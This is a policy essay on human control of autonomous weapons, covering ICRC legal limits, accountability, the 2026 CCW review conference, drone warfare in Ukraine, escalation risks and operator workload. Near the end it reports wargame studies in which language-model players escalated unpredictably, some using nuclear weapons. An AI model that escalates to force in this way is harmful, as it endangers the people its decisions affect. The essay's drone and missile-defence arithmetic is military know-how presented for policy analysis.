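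Judging in advance whether a target is lawful is feasible only if its legal status is likely to stay the same. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature. A hotel is one only while troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge may become one because the enemy is about to cross it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike. A target profile that matched the bus when it carried soldiers would still match it when it carried civilians again. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature.

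A soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound, and there is no agreed way to surrender. Canada and the United States regard a white flag as a request to talk, while Belgium and France regard it as surrender. In an ICRC example, soldiers may attack a civilian who is stealing weapons from a military base to help the enemy, but not one who is stealing them for personal gain.

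A human drone pilot could not see the thief's motive either, so this example shows less about machines than the ICRC suggests. But the pilot can wait, ask someone or hold fire, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Engineers could program a weapon to hold fire in doubtful cases too, but it would then hardly ever attack anyone. The ICRC's example of surrender is more persuasive, because a swarm that keeps striking soldiers who have surrendered or lost consciousness could leave no survivors. Fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors is a crime known as denying quarter.

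An attack can be disproportionate even if the weapon is restricted to tanks. A tank in an empty field and a tank beside a clinic have the same target profile, but an attack on the second could kill patients. The commander therefore also has to know the targets' surroundings, which is realistic only for a small area and a short time.

The ICRC asks commanders to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Suppose each strike has a probability *p* of hitting something protected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* strikes is

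1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each strike has a 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 10 percent over ten strikes and 40 percent over fifty. No army could promise better with ordinary shells, and the law requires only feasible precautions and an honest judgment based on the available information. A more defensible version of the standard would require commanders to know roughly what the error rate per strike is and to limit the number of strikes accordingly. They should also remember that software errors are often not independent, because a fault that makes one drone mistake a school bus for a troop carrier will be in every drone running the same software.

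The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using them to "blind firing", and thinks that weapons that keep learning during an attack would probably always be unlawful. Requiring an explanation may be too strict, since an artillery officer need not explain the turbulence that scatters shells as long as tests have shown how far they scatter. But decoys and camouflage can make tests a poor guide to how an autonomous weapon will behave in an attack.

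### Who answers for a mistake

Campaigners also argue that someone must answer for an unlawful attack. The legal news site Jurist reports that Human Rights Watch has warned of accountability gaps in AI weaponry. Criminal courts normally convict people only for what they intended, knew about or recklessly ignored. If a drone strikes a wedding, the commander may have had no reason to expect it, and the programmers may have written the code years earlier for a different war. Perhaps none of them committed a crime, even though they all contributed to the deaths.

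Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reply that human decisions lead up to every deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. Deveraux's accountability pillar depends on a similar idea. People do make those decisions, but that doesn't determine which of them should answer for the result. Hepworth and colleagues would rely on controls across the military unit, whereas criminal courts try individuals. The gap is smaller for compensation, because a state is responsible for its forces' violations even when no individual is guilty.

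The blame may also fall on somebody who had little power to prevent the mistake. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that built it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on their panel had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

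The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is less clear-cut. The safety driver had been looking at her phone when the car hit a pedestrian. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. She was not powerless, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and people do that job badly, as experiments on operators' errors also suggest.

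A rule that merely requires a human in the loop would invite this. A government could comply by paying a corporal to press "approve" every five seconds. Advocates reply that this is why they insist on *meaningful* control. Hepworth and colleagues, who are critics of the idea, find four elements that its definitions tend to share:

- trained operators who receive clear, reliable information
- a way to intervene, with enough time to understand the situation first
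- a well-tested, predictable weapon
- accountability that runs from the weapon's design to its retirement

The corporal fails the second test, so in principle most of the blame should go to whoever gave him only five seconds to decide. But in a real inquiry, his approval will be on file with his name and the exact time, while the records of the decision to give him so little time may be scattered across years of staffing plans and budget minutes. Investigators would need those records as well as the weapon's log.

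### Three forms of control

At the United Nations, governments discuss three ways to control an autonomous weapon. They can limit the weapon itself, limit where and when it is used, or require that people can intervene during use. According to the ICRC, armed forces already do all three with most of their autonomous weapons, apart from mines.

| Form of control | Current practice | Needs a working link? | What commanders give up |
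|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | It attacks only missiles, radars, warships and the like | No | Other kinds of target |
| Limits on place and time | It stays in one place, or barriers keep civilians out | No | Reach and persistence |
| Human intervention | An operator watches in real time and can cancel | Yes | Speed, and attacks beyond the reach of the link |

An operator's ability to intervene and limits on a weapon's targets, place and time of use can partly replace one another. A sailor beside a ship's defensive gun has a reliable connection to it but perhaps only seconds to react, so it helps that the gun fires at incoming missiles over open water. If a drone will be out of contact, nobody can intervene, and control depends entirely on those limits.

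The main forum for intergovernmental debate on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) makes decisions by consensus. According to an undated ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General, the group agreed in 2023 that control is needed to comply with the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Since then, governments have argued mostly about how much control is needed and whether to make new law.

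The experts have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is easier to agree on because it leaves more to the context. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives a draft definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will reports that some observers objected to the return of the word "identify". A government could argue that a mine, or a drone that dives at any strong source of heat, does not identify anything and so falls outside the definition.

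The experts' July 2026 draft contained all three elements that a treaty would need: a definition, prohibitions and specific measures for human control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft but asked for the addition of a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The 2025 drafts had included that rule, but the experts later removed it.

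### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues object that control defeats the purpose of autonomy. They define meaningful human control as direct supervision of the machine by an operator who can intervene. This requires a link that the enemy can jam, and it slows a machine that an army bought partly for its speed. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. Like the British note of 2018, they want to extend mission command to machines, with the commander also setting limits and an acceptable level of risk.

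In their example, a robotic vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital and offers the commander three routes. She picks the partly hidden one and tells the vehicle to favour concealment over speed. If a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The way round adds 7 percent, and the vehicle's message asking for guidance does not get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the message reaches her.

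Few people would want the ambulance to wait beside the tree, but a weapon that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact would be what the ICRC fears. If the commander has checked one valley for civilians, the weapon must not continue into the next, even if doing so would serve her intent. Directive 3000.09's rule on time and area supports the same restriction. Command of weapons would therefore need some limits that the machine can never override, and these would make it much like the ICRC's limits on targets, place and time.

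The objection also addresses a stricter demand than most governments make. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes without human intervention after activation, and it does not want to ban all such weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the experts that "control" and "judgment" should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control". Some participants want people to retain control over a weapon's critical functions, which usually means selecting and attacking targets. Hepworth and colleagues' criticism of that position is fair if it means continuous supervision, but the criticism has little force against a limit that a commander sets before launch.

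### Where commanders agree, and what they would give up

Commanders also want predictable weapons, since a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a warhead and might hit their own troops. Both they and the ICRC want weapons tested in realistic conditions. The ICRC (2026) has also tried to persuade manufacturers, arguing in an August advocacy paper that clear rules would reduce legal risks and avoid expensive redesigns.

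The rules would also leave much current equipment unrestricted. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous just because it navigates by itself or homes in on a target that a person has already chosen. The drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck would therefore remain legal, even under jamming. The definition also excludes software that recommends targets to people. The mistaken strike on the girls' school in Iran, where planners chose the target from bad data, would probably not have broken any of the proposed rules.

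The ban on targeting people would limit commanders more. If infantry were about to overrun a small unit at night while the enemy jammed its radios, the unit could still use rifles and artillery, but it could not release drones to hunt the attackers autonomously. The restriction to objects that are military by nature would also rule out autonomous attacks on civilian fuel tankers that the enemy has taken for its own use, even on the supply road that Deveraux wants to close.

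Deveraux suggests similar restrictions, but the Pentagon could lift them in an emergency. A treaty is supposed to hold even then, which planners who expect to face an enemy that accepts no such limits see as a serious weakness. The ICRC replies that armies currently use autonomous weapons mostly against objects, and that a ban would work best if governments agreed on it before anyone developed autonomous weapons that target people.

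Better software could weaken the legal argument for human control. If machines came to recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened young soldier, a ban on autonomous weapons might lead to more deaths. Many advocates would still want a ban, because they also object to letting a machine decide to kill, however reliable it is. The ICRC (2022) described such weapons as replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". Stop Killer Robots (2026) warned in August that diplomats' growing focus on legal compliance could push this broader concern aside.

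### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down. The convention's members then had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16. Four days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

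Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly had also called on the convention's members to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations". Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, since a country can favour binding rules without liking a particular draft. Jurist also describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker claim than the headline's.

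Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Løvold, who favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish in a year. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and had delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. Turkey had also told the experts that their work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

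Løvold describes how the text shrank. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs used in the experts' 2023 mandate. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both phrases were gone.

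The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the experts will have 2027 and 2028 to write it. Governments will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In 2023, governments asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument". The new wording is slightly stronger and requires the experts to produce a complete text, but Russia or the United States can still block that text or its adoption as a binding protocol.

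A treaty with specific rules could still help even if existing law already forbids a reckless attack with an autonomous weapon. Russia objects that existing law is enough, and the ICRC also derives many of its limits from that law. But general rules leave each government to decide for itself how large a search area is reasonable or how much testing is enough. A specific rule, such as a ban on weapons that target people, is easier to teach and harder to explain away. Anti-personnel mines are a precedent. Indiscriminate attacks were already illegal, but armies kept laying these mines in huge numbers, and governments eventually banned the weapon itself.

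They did so outside the convention, after its consensus rule had produced only a partial restriction. Løvold thinks that states which want rules on autonomous weapons will now have to go elsewhere too. They could then write a stronger treaty without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to obey it. Members can also leave. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, decided to withdraw from the mine ban to regain the option of using mines.

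## Speed and data links

Requiring a person to approve or supervise each attack puts a military at almost no disadvantage in some engagements, but in others it could lead to the loss of a ship or a base. The requirement becomes a serious handicap when people have too little time to decide, or when the data link is slow, jammed or likely to give away the crew's position. Time pressure and data link problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A sailor beside a ship's defensive gun lacks only time, while the crew of a long-range drone may have hours to decide but no connection to the aircraft.

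### A time budget for missile defence

If a radar detects a missile 30 miles from a base, and the missile covers a mile a second, it will arrive in 30 seconds. The defenders have less time than that to decide what to do, because they also have to confirm that the radar has found something real, identify it, and leave time for an interceptor to reach it.

Say that confirming the detection takes 2 seconds and identification takes 3. The interceptor also flies at a mile a second, and must hit the missile at least 5 miles from the base. The missile reaches that point after 25 seconds. Subtracting 5 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 5 for detection and identification leaves 15 seconds for a person. In general, the time left is

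*T* = (*D* − *x*) / *v* − *x* / *u* − *p*,

where *D* is the distance at detection, *x* the distance at which the interceptor must hit, *v* and *u* the speeds of the missile and the interceptor, and *p* the time for detection and identification. (Apart from the missile's speed and the 30 miles, the numbers here are round guesses, and real ones vary a lot between systems.)

Fifteen seconds is enough for a trained operator facing one missile. The operator in the earlier brain-interface example took 7.4 seconds to understand an alert, decide and press a button. But interceptors can miss, so defenders want time for a second shot. If they need 2 seconds to see that the first shot has missed, they have to attempt the first interception 12 miles out, which by the same calculation leaves the operator only 1 second to respond. An operator who takes 7.4 seconds leaves no time for a second shot. If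 each interceptor hits 70 percent of the time and misses are independent, a second shot raises the share of missiles stopped from 70 to 91 percent.

Whether asking the operator is worth the delay depends mostly on the mix of missiles and aircraft in the sky. Suppose the computer labels 100 radar tracks as hostile, of which 99 are missiles and one is a friendly aircraft, and the operator catches half of these errors. (Radar software makes such mistakes, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.) Compared with automatic fire, asking the operator lets about 21 more missiles through and saves a little over half an aircraft on average. With one missile and 99 aircraft, it would save about 55 aircraft and let through an extra 0.2 of a missile. A base near a civilian airport should therefore use different settings under bombardment than on a quiet day.

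Defenders can also gain time by detecting the missile farther away. In this example, each extra mile of detection range adds a second, so a radar that found the missile at 60 miles would leave the person 31 seconds, even with time reserved for a second shot. That would do far more to preserve human control than a faster interface would.

Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, traces the likely path of a warning about a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula. The warning would go from sensors on the ground and in space through automated processing, data links and command networks before any human decision-maker saw it. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives an attacker another place to interfere. The decision-maker would have time to accept or reject the warning, but probably not to check how the machines produced it.

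In a 2025 position paper on small drones, summarized in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, Captain Hudson Pearce proposes that software combine the data and offer the operator a few clear options. This could shorten the time needed to understand an alert, the longest step in the earlier example, but it would not help an operator with one second left. For those cases, the practical choice is whether to switch on automatic fire in advance, for a limited time and against a limited kind of target.

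### Targets that stay put

Fixed targets such as ammunition depots and oil refineries leave time for human review. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS paper, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range strike drone. Before a mission he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that covers the target and the flight minute by minute. One of his targets was more than 1,250 kilometres away. At an assumed 150 kilometres per hour, the flight would take over eight hours, and a ten-minute call to a lawyer would add about 2 percent to that time.

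The Lyutyi, one of the most effective long-range drones of the war, is reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries. Its missions are planned slowly and carefully, and it flies parts of its route alone, but the final approach is mainly manual. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the drone stays in contact with its operators.

Many targets leave more time for a decision than a missile does, but less than a refinery does. A rocket launcher, for example, may fire and drive away within minutes. If such launchers stay in place for 10 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that one is still there after a check lasting *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/10). A one-minute check loses about 10 percent of the targets, and a ten-minute check loses 63 percent. A commander might gladly accept a one-minute check to avoid hitting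 a school, but refuse a ten-minute check when the launcher is about to fire on a town.

### What a delay on the link costs

An operator with a slow link acts on an outdated picture, even with plenty of time to choose a target. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties facing Ukrainian pilots of first-person-view drones. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour moves about 33 to 50 metres.

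A pilot can aim ahead of a truck that holds its speed, but the aim will be off if the driver does something unexpected. If he brakes at 4 metres per second squared just as the delay begins, then after *t* seconds the truck is ½ × 4 × *t*² metres behind where the pilot expected it.

| Delay | Distance the truck covers at a steady 60 km/h | Pilot's error if the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 3 metres | 0.1 metres |
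| 1 second | 17 metres | 2 metres |
| 2 seconds | 33 metres | 8 metres |
| 3 seconds | 50 metres | 18 metres |

The error grows with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay from three seconds to one reduces the error by eight-ninths. Three-second delays are probably occasional, since nobody could fly a fast drone by hand for long with such a lag. But one just before impact is enough to make the drone miss a moving vehicle, which is why CSIS suggests that software may need to fly the last stretch of such a strike.

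### Jamming, cables and satellites in Ukraine

Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 percent. Jamming is a major cause of failure, but hills and buildings also block radio signals, targets move, and tired pilots make mistakes. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of drones that jamming brings down. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

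A good data link can quickly become inadequate when opponents jam more heavily. The American manufacturer Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting opponents who did little jamming. In Ukraine in 2022, the drone lost contact with its operators and its range fell, which hurt the company's reputation. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while they developed a better drone.

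Jamming also protects cities, but only against drones that need a signal. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that electronic defences over Kyiv block Shaheds (Russia's long-range attack drones) that rely on radio or GPS, but that autonomous ones still hit the city. "Autonomous" may mean only that these drones navigate on their own, since a drone sent to a particular building doesn't have to choose a target.

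Ukrainian units have often responded to jamming by keeping the pilot and replacing the radio link with a long fibre-optic cable that the drone trails behind it, which leaves no radio signal to jam. By September 2026, such drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. This weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to let weapons choose their own targets. With a cable, the pilot can watch and steer until impact, and the drone gives off no control signal that might lead the enemy to the crew, which worries pilots because the enemy fires on crews it finds. But the cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break, and a crew still has to fly every drone.

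The Ukrainians use satellites to control drones over Crimea's highways because a cable can't reach them from the other side of the front. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone with a petrol engine and a wooden propeller. A pilot in a control room anywhere in Ukraine can fly it through a satellite internet connection. This protects the pilot but makes the operation depend on a network that may fail. In October 2026, *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026) reported that outages of the satellite service threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones. Losing the connection is especially harmful during an interception because the target is also fast, so the crew can't wait for the connection to return.

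### Automated final approach

The other common response is to automate only the end of the flight, after the pilot has marked a target. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, describes growing use of drones that can finish a mission this way after jamming has cut them off. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module for this costs about $50 to $100.

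The most widely quoted measure of the benefit also comes from CSIS, which reports that automated navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A unit could then expect to use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with manufacturers, several of whom sell the technology. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that Bondar is a former adviser to Kyiv. Interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figures, which makes them more credible, but people who work on the same front may repeat the same rule of thumb, and none of the figures come from a controlled trial.

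The size of the improvement is also less certain than it looks. CSIS calls it "three to four times", which fits a rise from 20 percent. A rise from 10 percent would be at least sevenfold. For a skilled pilot who already succeeds half the time, 75 percent is only 1.5 times as good. The comparison is fair only if both rates count every drone launched. If 40 of every 100 drones fail before their pilots can mark a target, and software brings 75 percent of the rest to the target, then 45 percent of launches succeed. That would still be a large gain over 15 percent and would save many drones.

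Manufacturers and journalists disagree about whether these drones can hit moving targets. The manufacturers of one widely used system say it can strike vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres per hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that such drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". Perhaps only the best systems can, and only in good conditions. CSIS reports that even against a tank, the software usually gets the drone to the vehicle but not reliably to its weakest point.

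A person still chooses the target in these attacks, but may have to do so earlier. CSIS reports that the range at which the software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. At an assumed 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers these distances in 11, 36 and 72 seconds. If the link fails just after the pilot marks a target at 2 kilometres, the drone flies for over a minute with nobody able to stop the attack. At longer range, the pilot also has a smaller, blurrier image to judge from. Better software may therefore unintentionally reduce the human's part in the attack.

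### How far full autonomy has gone

Automated final approach was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built or ordered that year. CSIS found in 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Even in a December 2024 attack near Kharkiv that involved dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, people controlled the machines remotely. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" said that "what exists now is task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or guiding the drone into it.

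One reported exception became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode", set to destroy whatever they found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. According to Tom's Hardware, crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

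The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and was speaking at a press event at a Ukrainian embassy. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that there was apparently no video of what the drones attacked. Artillery or another drone could also account for bodies near a contested town. If the story is true, it shows that a weapon can kill people without human supervision, as landmines already can. It does not show that the drones could tell a soldier from a farmer, which their instructions did not require. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the test as a one-off and notes that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage.

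Those rules may not last. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. Ukraine's experience partly supports this, because each step away from relying on the radio link has saved drones. But most of the reported gain comes from automating the flight after a person has picked a target. Letting the drone pick its own target would help most where jamming covers the whole area and a cable cannot reach, because nobody would see the target in time to mark it. Those are also the conditions in which advocates of deciding before launch most want to use autonomous weapons.

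### Escalation at machine speed

The slowness of human decisions can also be useful. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes a fear among American and Chinese writers that combat might become too fast for armed forces to keep up without handing operations to machines. Some Americans call this "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars call it a battlefield "singularity". Leaders might then lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war, even though competition had made each decision to delegate seem necessary.

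Suppose two navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats, and each has programmed its boats to return fire at once. A faulty sensor on one boat reports an attack. If each exchange of fire takes 10 seconds and headquarters needs five minutes to learn what is happening, the boats could exchange fire 30 times before an admiral can order a halt. Each navy's rule is defensive and would probably pass a review. The trading programs in the flash crash of 2010 interacted in a similar way, but a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone, and no one has the authority to halt two hostile navies.

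RAND explored this danger in a wargame about conventional conflict, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems and could adjust how autonomously these systems operated. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

The players also used the settings to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that only the other driver can now prevent a crash. That works only if the other driver sees it happen. A rival cannot see a software setting and may not believe an announcement about it, so both sides could give up control without intimidating each other.

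Wong and colleagues thought that crewed systems might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. They expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If a ship fires wide and then turns away, for example, a captain may realise that it is offering to de-escalate, but software built to recognise attacks may detect only the shot.

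A single exploratory game can show how such an accident might begin, but not how likely it is. Players also know that nobody will die. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) warn that wargames strongly bias people towards action in a way that real crises do not.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis simulations run in early 2023 as a randomised trial, a more rigorous design than RAND's single game. The researchers varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI and found no observable effect on the players' strategies, which generally combined several instruments of power. This doesn't contradict RAND's finding, because the trial tested whether a rival's AI changes what people decide, whereas the escalation in RAND's game came from the speed of the machines.

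Other researchers have let AI models play the leaders. Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, published a brief in 2024 on a simulation with five large language models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson cite a study by Kenneth Payne that found that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of simulations.

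League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got different results when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that this goal, rather than something in the models, caused the escalation. They do not claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their game, unlike Payne's, let players describe any move instead of choosing from a menu.

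These games provide little evidence about speed, because the players took turns. A president can refuse a model's advice to attack, but cannot recall a missile that a machine has already launched. The results do suggest that the goals people give a machine deserve as much scrutiny as its reaction time. An older worry is that leaders will use force more readily if they can send robots instead of soldiers, but RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) calls the effect unclear.

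Some fast machines carry less risk of escalation than others. A gun that destroys incoming missiles attacks nobody's territory, and if it works, the government using it has less reason to retaliate within minutes. Automatic retaliation removes the time to decide whether to respond. A state can therefore automate interception and leave the decision to retaliate to people. This separation is harder to maintain if the same system may also fire at the aircraft or ship that launched the missile, because there may be a crew on board.

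Governments can also reduce accidental encounters. Breaking Defense reports on a wargame about safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. A side that follows the rules makes its own machines less likely to start a fight. But it can't fix the other side's sensors, and one faulty boat was enough to start the fight in the strait.

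## How many machines one person can direct

A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming, but its pilot can still fly only one drone at a time. If every drone needs one person's full attention, an army that wants to fly a thousand more needs a thousand more pilots. Planners who hope to field large numbers of cheap machines therefore want each person to direct several. CNAS's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) argues that the same number of personnel can bring more combat power to a fight once they command missions instead of piloting vehicles.

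The gain is small if only the pilot's job changes. Suppose a unit has 60 people, and each drone needs a pilot and three others. The unit can then run 15 drones at once. If new software lets one pilot direct four drones, but each drone still needs the other three people, four drones take 13 people instead of 16, and the unit can run about 18. To run many more, it also has to use fewer people per drone in the other jobs.

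### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct at once without performance falling off. To estimate it, researchers measure two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can keep working well enough after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it before it can work alone again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as their measure of a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, explained that one person can operate more robots if the robots tolerate more neglect and need less time per interaction. The usual formula is

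*F* = *NT* / *IT* + 1,

where *F* is the fan-out, *NT* the neglect time and *IT* the interaction time.

Say a drone can search alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds the operator can give 20 seconds to each of three other drones, then return to the first just as it needs help. The fan-out is 60 / 20 + 1, or four.

Engineers could raise this to seven either by enabling the drone to work alone for 120 seconds or by improving the interface until each interaction takes 10 seconds. In practice, improving the interface can achieve less, because it mainly saves time on giving commands. In the earlier example of an operator answering an alert, giving the command took only 0.4 of the 7.4 seconds.

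Sycara (2016) describes the fan-out figure as an upper bound with many practical limits and applies it only to robots that work independently. In this example, an operator with four drones would have to be busy every second, notice every alert immediately and always turn to the right drone.

### Waiting for the operator

Real machines spend time waiting. Slides from an MIT course distinguish three kinds of wait. A drone waits while the operator works out its problem and fixes it, while the operator is dealing with other drones, and while the operator has yet to respond to a new situation. The interaction time already includes fixing the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, take the other waits into account too, which changes the formula to

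*F* = *NT* / (*IT* + *W*) + 1,

where *W* is the extra waiting time. If each drone in the example waits 10 seconds, the operator can direct three drones instead of four. If each waits 40 seconds, the operator can direct only two.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of identical, independent drones, counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation. Cummings and Mitchell also tested a highly automated system in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions. Operators still took time to grasp new situations, so the predicted capacity fell by 36 percent, even though the automation should have eased the queues and shortened the interactions. An operator predicted to handle four drones before waits are counted could handle only one after a 67 percent cut,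 or two after a 36 percent cut.

The time a drone waits for its operator also grows much faster than the operator's workload. Suppose that alerts arrive at random and take 20 seconds to handle on average, with some taking much longer than others. By a standard result in queueing theory, a drone waits an average of 20 seconds for an operator who is busy half the time, 80 seconds for one who is busy 80 percent of the time, and three minutes for one who is busy 90 percent of the time. *Modeling Workload Impact* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that busier operators were also slower to switch their attention to a vehicle that needed it, so an extra drone lengthens waits by more than queueing alone would.

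Better software can shorten the queue. Sycara and Lewis report experiments in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* in which people supervised simulated rescue robots that searched for victims and sometimes got stuck. Operators did worse when the screen showed only the oldest request for help than when it showed the whole list. In a later experiment with four types of fault, directing operators to the quickest repair also gave better results than showing the oldest request, though some of the differences could have been due to chance. Handling the quickest request first is sensible for stuck robots but risky for weapons, because the request that takes longest might come from a drone that has found something that could be a rocket launcher or a fuel tanker, and the rule would leave it until last.

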